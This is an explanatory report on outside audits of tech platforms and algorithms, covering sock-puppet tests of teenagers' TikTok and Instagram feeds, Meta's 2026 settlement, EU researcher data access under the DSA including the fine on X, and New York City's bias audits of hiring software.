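### The government's turn against researchers

The FTC defended researchers against Facebook in 2021, but in 2025, under new leadership, it investigated Media Matters over the group's dealings with advertisers. A federal judge blocked the investigation that August and found that "retaliatory animus" had motivated it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025).

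A House subcommittee had already subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down in 2024.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. That December, after the European Commission fined X, Rubio applied the policy to five people and barred them from the United States. One, Thierry Breton, had been a European commissioner. The others ran private organizations:

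- Imran Ahmed heads CCDH.
- Clare Melford heads the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse.

The State Department also told officials who review skilled-worker visas to look for applicants who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to try to find them ineligible.

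The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued over the policy in March 2026. It told the court that some foreign members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or planned to leave the country, and that it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On July 14, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. According to the legal blog internetcases, he reasoned that the government may have good grounds to exclude foreign officials who use state power to censor, but that the policy also punished private researchers for their views, which probably violates the First Amendment. The coalition has since asked him to clarify the order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

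Ahmed, a permanent US resident whose wife and child are citizens, needed separate protection because Rubio had declared him deportable. A court temporarily blocked his detention in December 2025. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed his suit on September 8, 2026 (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She said that Ahmed might well have valid claims but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without the power to hear them. She left the block in place for five business days so he could appeal. Ahmed's side asked her to extend it, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026).

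## Tests of teenagers' feeds and safety settings, 2021–2026

In 2021, when academics had barely audited TikTok, *The Wall Street Journal* tested it with more than 100 automated accounts. TikTok is open to anyone aged 13 or over, and most users watch its For You feed, an endless series of short videos that software picks for each person. Reporters and campaigners have mostly used sock puppets to study what the feed shows teenagers, because it would be irresponsible to ask a real 13-year-old to watch videos about suicide.

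### TikTok's For You feed

For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021), the *Journal* gave each account an age, a location and some interests, which the account signalled only by pausing on matching videos or rewatching them. One account lingered on sad videos. Within 40 minutes they dominated its feed, and 93% of what TikTok then showed it concerned sadness or depression. TikTok replied that real people have more varied interests than the *Journal*'s accounts did. That is true of most people, though a depressed teenager may behave much like the account. The test therefore shows what the feed can do to someone who dwells on one subject, but not how many users this happens to.

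That September, the *Journal* reported on 31 accounts registered to users aged 13 to 15. TikTok showed one of them at least 569 videos about drugs. The reporters sent the company 974 of the videos the accounts had received, all about drugs, pornography or other adult subjects. Of these, 169 had already disappeared from the site, and another 255 disappeared afterwards. TikTok acknowledged that it did not separate videos for adults from videos for minors, and said it was working on a filter.

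In December 2021, the *Journal* reported that a dozen accounts registered as 13-year-olds had received tens of thousands of weight-loss videos within weeks. The day before the article came out, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending too many videos on one subject, such as extreme dieting or sadness.

TikTok published no measurements that would let outsiders check this, and later tests kept finding the problem. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), CCDH opened eight accounts as 13-year-olds and recorded their first 30 minutes, pausing on and liking videos about body image and mental health. TikTok showed one account a video about suicide in under three minutes. The company again said that the accounts did not behave like real people.

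Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) answered part of this objection by including comparison accounts that showed no interest in mental health. It used more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to the accounts that did show an interest were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as the comparison accounts got. TikTok pointed Amnesty to its content rules and said it was developing a company-wide process for checking its effects on human rights.

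Amnesty ran another test in France in 2025, using three accounts its researchers operated by hand. Within 45 minutes, two had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. TikTok's 2021 change did not stop feeds from narrowing, but outsiders can't tell whether it slowed the narrowing, because three accounts are very few and no team has repeated the *Journal*'s original measure.

TikTok's own staff had noticed the same thing. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a lawsuit whose redacted passages reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still read. NPR reported that one TikTok employee followed some accounts devoted to sadness and ended up in a "negative" filter bubble within 20 minutes. The same documents described a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. In TikTok's experiment, the tool reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Outsiders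 could have confirmed that the tool existed, but only TikTok could have measured its effect. TikTok said the lawsuit quoted outdated documents out of context.

### Decoys and safety tools on Meta's apps

Investigators for New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened decoy Facebook and Instagram accounts for fictitious children aged 14 and younger. According to the lawsuit Torrez filed in December 2023, Meta's apps showed these accounts sexual images they had not searched for, and dozens of adults contacted them and sent them sexual material. Meta replied that it used sophisticated technology against predators and had disabled more than half a million accounts in one month for breaking its child safety rules. It later called the investigation ethically compromised.

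The number of disabled accounts does not show how easily the remaining predators can find a child. Like Media Matters' screenshots of ads on X, the decoy accounts show only that the safeguards could fail, because the investigators designed the decoys to attract predators.

In 2024, the *Journal* and Laura Edelson, who had led the Ad Observatory project, separately tested Instagram's short videos with new accounts for 13-year-olds. The accounts watched suggestive videos to the end and skipped others. Instagram began recommending sexual videos within minutes, while similar tests on TikTok and Snapchat did not produce the same result. The comparison makes it harder to attribute Instagram's recommendations to the test accounts' behavior. Meta called the work an artificial experiment that did not match how teenagers use Instagram, but said it had recently reduced the amount of sensitive material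 they saw. The *Journal* also obtained an internal Meta analysis from 2022, which found that teenagers saw about three times as many forbidden posts containing nudity as users over 30.

Meta often responded to criticism by citing the number of safety tools it had introduced. When dozens of states sued it in October 2023, it said it had introduced "over 30 tools to support teens and their families", according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023). In September 2024, it began moving teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and restrict who can message them.

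*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) listed 53 safety tools that Meta had announced for teenagers on Instagram. The researchers were able to test 47 of them, one by one. The main author was Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer turned whistleblower, who worked with Edelson's research group and several child safety organizations.

| Result | Tools | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective, easy to get around or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
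| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as Meta described | 8 | 17% |

Reuters repeated some of the tests and found, for example, that a teenager could get around a block on searches for "skinny thighs" by leaving out the space. Meta said the report misrepresented how its tools worked. It also said that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, got less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

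Both could be right. The testers tried to defeat each tool, as a determined teenager or predator might, and gave minor and major tools equal weight. Meta described averages across millions of teenagers, many of whom never try to get around the tools. Anyone with a test account could repeat the search for "skinnythighs", but Meta's averages came from its own data.

### The 2026 trials

New Mexico's case was the first to produce a verdict. In March 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child.

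The largest case opened in federal court in Oakland on August 18. The states argued that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13. They sought $200 billion, according to *Meta commits to make platforms less harmful, but questions remain over implementation* (Benjamin, 2026). Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, testified on August 25 and was due to return the next morning. Instead, the two sides announced a settlement, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers spent the morning questioning them about it. According to the Daily Journal, she largely supported the deal but worried that teenagers would find ways around the controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents could not or would not supervise them.

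She signed the consent judgment the same day. Meta denies the allegations and any liability, and individuals and school districts can still sue (Rijo, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). Meta had already settled with one Kentucky school district, but about 1,200 others were still pursuing claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*.

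Meta's settlement with California is worth up to $17 billion over ten years, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), or about $18 billion, according to Meta (2026). About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar limits and making matching payments, which the judge doubted would happen. The guaranteed installments total about $1.17 billion a year (Rijo), roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (PBS News).

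### What Meta agreed to change, and who will check

Several of the promised changes are specific enough for an outsider to test with a teenager's account, but outsiders would have to rely on Meta or the official auditor to check others.

| Promise for users under 18 | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| A two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift | Keep using the apps for more than two hours |
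| A block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift | Open the apps at night |
| No visible like counts by default | Look at any post |
| The option of a feed without personalized recommendations | Compare accounts with different histories |
| A response to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | Not possible without Meta's records |
| Software that detects users' ages within set error limits | Not possible without users' real ages |

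According to Benjamin, the error limits are 3% for users aged 13 to 15 and 10% for those aged 16 and 17. These presumably refer to teenagers whom the software mistakes for adults. If so, up to 30 in every 1,000 users aged 13 to 15 could miss every other protection without Meta breaking its promise. The time limit and night block also do not apply to direct messages.

An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance once a year. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor can question staff and see company data, systems and records that are not legally privileged. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. The Colorado Attorney General's Office says the checks will cover both whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work. The auditor's role is much broader than Guidehouse's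 under the housing settlement, which was only to verify that Meta had met its numerical targets.

The auditor will serve for five years, but most of the promises last for ten. Those promises will have no auditor for their second five years, although the courts can still enforce them. The auditor will cover the whole initial term of the time limit and night block, which last only five years unless TikTok and YouTube sign up.

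Researchers gain less, though Meta will give a new research foundation data from users who consent. Outsiders have good reason to want to check this data, because Facebook once mistakenly left about half its US users out of a dataset for academics. Neither Meta's summary nor California's mentions any protection for outsiders who run decoy accounts. These accounts are the simplest way to check the daily limit, but they still break Meta's terms of service. Better age detection could also make the test harder, because Meta's software might correctly detect that an adult is running the teenager's account.

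### Audits or internal documents?

The multistate case relied mainly on Meta's internal documents. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of internal pages to the *Journal* and to regulators. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The states began investigating that year and later obtained more documents through the lawsuit. The Colorado Attorney General's Office cites Meta's internal documentation in its account of the case. Washington, DC's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, said that Meta's "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. The jury heard only a few witnesses before the trial ended, including two Meta whistleblowers and a psychology expert.

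The law explains much of this. The states accused Meta of deceiving the public, so they had to show that its statements were misleading, and evidence that staff knew better helped their case. Researchers can use a decoy account to prove that a safety tool fails, but not to find out what executives had read about it.

New Mexico based its original complaint mainly on its own decoy accounts, and internal documents came in later. Torrez did not join the multistate deal and told Fortune (2026) that it was weaker than what his state had won. Unlike most auditors, his office could use the accounts as evidence under a law it enforced, and Meta could not easily sue it for opening them.

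It is harder to tell what finally led Meta to settle. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *How will Meta's settlement impact social media?* that Meta settled a day after Mosseri first faced questions in court, but Rijo reports that the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years.

The terms also suggest that outside audits of recommendations had limited influence. Those on time limits, like counts, notifications and beauty filters match the states' claims about compulsive use and body image. Most of the sock-puppet tests had measured harmful recommendations, but Meta's promises on those were mainly to maintain, review and improve what it already does.

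### The European findings

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations breached the DSA by encouraging compulsive use. It considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, which fits the small effect in TikTok's own experiment. TikTok called the Commission's account false and without merit. The Commission later reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

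On November 6, the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed, which the *Journal* had tested five years earlier. The EU said the feed's "rabbit hole effect" could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

For the February finding, the Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and answers to formal questions, as well as published studies and interviews with experts. It has not announced a final decision in any of the three cases, so they do not yet require TikTok or Meta to change anything.

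### What has changed for teenagers so far

Teenagers on Instagram have Teen Accounts, with private profiles and content settings that Meta says were inspired by movie ratings. Meta has also blocked teenagers from using cosmetic surgery filters. TikTok has had a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers since 2023, but those aged 13 to 17 can enter a passcode to keep watching.

The settlement took effect on August 27, 2026, and Rijo reports that Meta has six months from then to make the product changes to Facebook and Instagram, so the deadline is in late February 2027. As of early December 2026, Meta was not known to have introduced the two-hour limit or the night block, and nobody outside the company had published a test of either.

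## Researchers' legal right to platform data in Europe, 2022–2026

Outside researchers long had to rely on data that platforms chose to share or that the researchers collected at their own legal risk. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which entered into force in November 2022, gives them a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. In *Time to Deliver*, Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) expected it to end researchers' reliance on a platform's goodwill or personal relationships for access. By late 2026, it had led to a fine against X and several court rulings, but to no known study based on a platform's internal records.

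### Public data and internal data

Article 40 offers two routes, named after its paragraphs.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Public posts and their like counts | Records of which videos the software recommended to whom |
| Who can apply | Researchers inside or outside universities | "Vetted researchers" at a university or other research organization |
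| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |
| Available since | August 2023 for the first platforms | October 29, 2025 |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also study "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad term that includes the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors or mental health. They don't have to live in the EU.

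Nobody could use the second route until the Commission had written detailed rules for it. It adopted them on July 2, 2025, and they took effect that October, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). Several national regulators and a group of researchers had tested the rules in a pilot. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers with experience of that pilot, warned that significant barriers remained in practice.

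### An invented study of a recommender system

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know how often a video platform fills teenagers' feeds with sad videos. Tests with fake accounts have shown that a feed can do this, but not how many real teenagers it happens to. The platform, like most of the largest ones, has its European headquarters in Ireland.

The team first has to decide which records to ask for, without knowing exactly what the company keeps. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a September 2026 talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said these catalogues are still superficial. The team asks for three months of recommendations to 50,000 randomly chosen accounts of users aged 13 to 17, with names removed. It also asks for the results of A/B tests, in which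 the company shows different users different versions of the feed and compares what they do.

The team applies through an EU web portal. It must prove where its members work and who funds the study, and explain how it will store the data and protect the people in it. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The German one can help with the application and give a first assessment, but the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. To compare two platforms, a team would have to apply separately for each.

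The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can refuse if the team fails any condition, for example because a sponsor has a commercial interest or the security plan is weak. It can also refuse if the team could get the data elsewhere. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the data must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate, so the regulator might ask why the team needs 50,000 accounts when 5,000 could answer the question.

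If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can't refuse, but it has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. The DSA allows this on only two grounds: the platform does not have the data, or giving access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also propose an alternative. Here it might offer the final score of each recommended video instead of the weights in its ranking formula. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, and the platform can also ask for mediation.

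The regulator also decides how the team gets the data. For teenagers' viewing records, it would probably require a secure computing environment where the team can run its analysis but take out only totals and averages. The team must publish its results free of charge.

Unlike the Meta Content Library or Facebook's 2020 election studies, this process does not let the company choose who studies it. But the company still prepares the data, so a vetted team would be wise to compare it with an independent source, such as data donated by volunteers.

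### How X handled requests for public data

X's record on the public route is the best documented because the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) draws on X's internal instructions and its files on individual applicants. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision in January 2026 as evidence of European censorship, and the Commission released it in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

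X was required to share public data with researchers from August 28, 2023, but it had no application form for the first ten weeks. It pointed researchers to its paid plans, and the cheapest useful one cost $5,000 a month. X later told the Commission that researchers could also have written to an email address, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known of a way to apply.

X opened its application form on November 9, 2023. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before January 26, 2024. By May 2024 it had accepted 4.7% of applications. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) cites this figure from the published decision, in which most similar figures are redacted.

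The Commission listed 12 applications that X had rejected even though they appeared to qualify, and it examined four of them in depth. It needed more than a low acceptance rate to prove that X broke the law, since many of the applications could have been poor. X made this objection to a survey in which researchers had reported their own rejections, but the Commission could also read the reasons X's staff had recorded.

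Much of the dispute concerned the word "solely". The DSA gives access to researchers who will use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who collects posts about elections in several countries, some in the EU, to study foreign influence campaigns. X would have rejected the project because it was not exclusively about the EU. The Commission replied that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, not the scope of the project, and that a comparison with other countries can contribute to understanding a risk in Europe.

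X also turned down two researchers because they worked outside the EU, one of them after four months of questions. It asked applicants about their organizations' board members and indirect sources of funding, which the law does not require. Two researchers told the Commission they suspected X of using the application form to find out who paid for research in their field. The suspicion was understandable because X was suing some of its critics at the time, but the Commission cited no evidence that X had used the answers this way. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other work. Most rejected applicants got a standard email with a note that nobody would read replies.

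X let successful applicants download a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter had once given academics. X's users write several hundred million a day. X objected that other platforms set stricter limits and that one applicant had asked for only 250,000 posts. It also limited access to six months at first, but the Commission did not find that this broke the law, according to Marsh and Seiling.

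### A check on TikTok's research tool

Researchers who get access through a platform's official tool may not notice when data is missing. In 2025, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues checked TikTok's research tool against videos that volunteers had donated from their own feeds. The tool returned nothing for about one video in eight. The missing videos included advertisements, TikTok's own videos and some from very popular accounts, and the researchers could not explain the gaps.

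They then set up a public page that checked every day whether the tool could find ten of the missing videos. This is an easy way to repeat an audit, though TikTok could have restored those ten videos without fixing the wider problem.

### Researchers take X to court in Berlin

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted public data from X to study the campaign for Germany's election on February 23, 2025. When X did not provide it, the group and the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal organization, asked a Berlin court for an emergency order. The court granted one on February 6. X contested the order, and in May the court reversed it because it found that the case did not meet the test of urgency. But the court accepted that researchers could bring such claims in Germany, not only in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters.

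In February 2026, a higher court in Berlin ruled for the same group in a second case and ordered X to give it access to public data about Hungary's election that April.

Researchers told the Commission that fake accounts and disinformation often disappear from X within weeks, so a researcher who wins a case after a year may find that the most important posts have gone. The rulings bind only the parties, and Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet decided whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves.

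### The fine on X

On December 5, 2025, X became the first company to be fined under the DSA. The €120 million total had three parts:

- €45 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, which people could buy without proving who they were;
- €35 million for an archive of advertisements that outsiders could not search properly;
- €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data.

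X's terms forbid scraping, the automatic collection of posts, without its written consent. In the decision, the Commission also found that X could not apply this ban to researchers who qualify under Article 40(12), or make them ask for permission first. It reasoned that X's official data tool cannot replace scraping, because researchers who study a recommender system need to probe it and observe how it reacts, as in a sock-puppet audit. The researchers must still meet the law's conditions on security and independence, and Marsh and Seiling warn that X could block a researcher's scraper until the researcher shows that they meet these conditions.

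X had to submit a plan for fixing its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision set a separate deadline for the checkmarks, so the plan did not cover them. In the plan, which the Commission accepted on July 16, 2026, X promised to screen applications faster, provide data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. It also promised to improve the archive's search function and provide more information about each advertisement.

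X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised that the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Board's doubt is serious because the Commission would use the audit to learn whether the changes work.

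Outsiders can check whether access has improved without waiting for that audit, by reading X's terms, submitting applications and counting how many X approves. The DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project at two German research institutions, already collects researchers' experiences with applications. As of early December 2026, nobody outside X is known to have confirmed an improvement.

### X's appeal and the US government

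On February 16, 2026, X, Elon Musk and X.AI Holdings, another company in Musk's group, each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarizes one of the three cases, in which X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission read into Article 40(12) duties that the law does not contain. The company also argues that it is not the provider of X, that the Commission denied it full access to the evidence, and that the fine did not account for how new the rules were. The Commission had, however, treated the law's newness as a reason for a lower fine.

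On September 24, 2026, the US government asked to join X's and Musk's cases on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said the next day that the Commission had "a solid case" and would defend it in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The court is not known to have ruled. If it accepts the argument about Article 40(12), researchers could lose the Commission's clearest statement that they may scrape, and other platforms would have less reason to change their terms.

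### The findings against Meta and TikTok

On October 24, 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It suspected that their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta disagreed and said it had already changed its data tools to comply with the DSA. TikTok said that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in direct tension with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two laws.

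That December, TikTok settled the separate case about its advertising archive, but the investigation into researcher access continued, according to MLex (2025). Neither company's case is known to have led to a final decision or binding commitment on researcher access since then. The Commission fined X almost 17 months after issuing preliminary findings against it.

### The platforms' objections

TikTok's concern about privacy is reasonable in principle, since the people who wrote the posts have not consented to being studied. X pointed to Clearview AI, which had scraped photographs of people from social media to build its face recognition product. X added that the DSA tells platforms to remove identifying details where possible, and that nobody can do this when data is scraped.

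The Commission replied that Article 40 covers only researchers who can protect the data, so a company like Clearview would not qualify. X could still ban everyone else and use technical checks to find them. Platforms must remove identifying details only when they hand over data, and not if doing so would make the research impossible. X's privacy argument is also hard to reconcile with its business, since anyone could pay $5,000 a month for the same level of access X gave approved researchers. But the people in the data are still at risk if a university is careless with it. Their protection depends on someone enforcing the security conditions, and a researcher who scrapes without asking may begin before anyone has checked that those conditions are met.

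X objected on security grounds that scrapers send millions or even billions of requests, which slow its servers, and that free access for scrapers encourages fake accounts and spam. The Commission answered that qualified researchers are far fewer than the commercial scrapers X had in mind. The Commission is probably right about the total load, but a single badly written program can still cause trouble, and the decision still allows X to run technical checks.

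X also claimed that scraping would cost it revenue from developers who might otherwise pay for access, and that a duty to allow scraping would interfere with its property rights. The Commission noted that an exemption could be limited to qualified researchers, so X would lose only sales to people legally entitled to free access.

Trade secrets matter more for internal data. A ranking formula may be very valuable to a competitor, and a platform can't easily predict what a researcher could reconstruct from detailed records. Under the DSA, the company proposes an alternative and the regulator decides, as in the invented study. The law's preamble says that commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. Weller recalled that platforms had also argued that researchers would handle sensitive data negligently, although the same companies regularly sell data.

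No regulator is known to have decided such a dispute. Weller said on September 16, 2026, almost eleven months after the rules took effect, that regulators had not approved any request for internal data. They were putting applicants through several rounds of questions, and the Irish regulator was responsible for most of the platforms. No approval is known since then, and no published study has used the data.

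## Audits required by law and paid for by the company, 2021–2026

Researchers who request platform data in Europe choose their own questions, but in most legally required audits, the company being audited hires the auditor. Companies were buying audits of their algorithms before any law required them, and a dispute in 2021 showed that such an audit could mean very little.

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from résumés, video interviews and games. More than 700 companies used it, including Delta, Hilton and Unilever. In January 2021 HireVue publicized an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. In its press release, HireVue quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

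According to VentureBeat, ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered only the company's ready-made tests for people early in their careers. ORCAA asked staff, customers and test-takers what harm the software might do, but its eight-page report contained no analysis of the code or training data. Readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the report. HireVue had also just dropped facial analysis, its most criticized feature, but it had decided to do so before the audit. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, attributed the decision to bad press and an internal review.

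Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results to get favorable press, which Parker denied. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, blamed such disputes partly on the lack of legal standards. No law specified what an algorithm audit had to contain, so auditors decided for themselves.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, calls it the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for jobs and promotions.

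New York City's law on automated hiring tools places the duties on employers and employment agencies, not on the firms that sell the software. An employer must get an independent audit no more than a year before it uses the tool, post a summary on its website, and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The law covers a fully remote job if the employer's only office is in the city, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

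The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) include an example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

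Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and Sweeney applied the same threshold to arrest ads. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though a rejected applicant could still sue under other laws.

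When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top candidates. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

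The rules apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives equal weight to the software's score and a recruiter's rating is therefore not covered, even if a low score ruins many applicants' chances. The employer decides for itself whether the rules apply and does not have to publish its reasoning.

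For *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a team from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society interviewed auditors and people who knew how the city had drafted the law. One interviewee, whose company helped employers prepare for audits, said heavy lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed the law. Early drafts had also covered the software vendors.

Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A missing report could mean that an employer was breaking the law, that it used no such software, or that it had decided its software was exempt. An outsider can't tell which, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

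Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on the largest search and reported a similar result in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. Applicants could therefore learn very little about most large employers from the audits the law required. The difference does not show how many companies broke the law, because some tracking software only stores applications and some of the companies may not have been hiring in New York.

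### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the ratios in a smaller collection were above 0.8. Both can be true because a report contains about 30 ratios on average, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to count an audit in the 53%.

Neither figure is very reliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have had:

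lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 25 applicants did not give their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 125, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool had selected all 25 women, the ratio would rise to 1.12. On the worst assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, but this is unlikely because the missing applicants would all have to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, that figure fell to 28%.

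The law also lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. One auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to contain some of the same results, so a JetBlue applicant could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue. Pooling can also hide bias. If a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job but 1.0 for the two combined. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study which found that hiring tools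 can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

Yearly audits should also show whether a tool has become fairer. But only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the year before. Employers sometimes posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier results. Most reports gave no version number for the software, so when a ratio changed, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether the tool had changed too.

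The auditors whom Groves's team interviewed said their biggest difficulty was getting data from companies. They also said the law helped by giving them a standard test, which had been missing in HireVue's case. According to them, it led some clients to adopt wider safeguards for their use of AI, though no outsider has measured those safeguards.

### Two complaints in two years

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints, which an applicant has no reason to file if they never learn that software rejected them.

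In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

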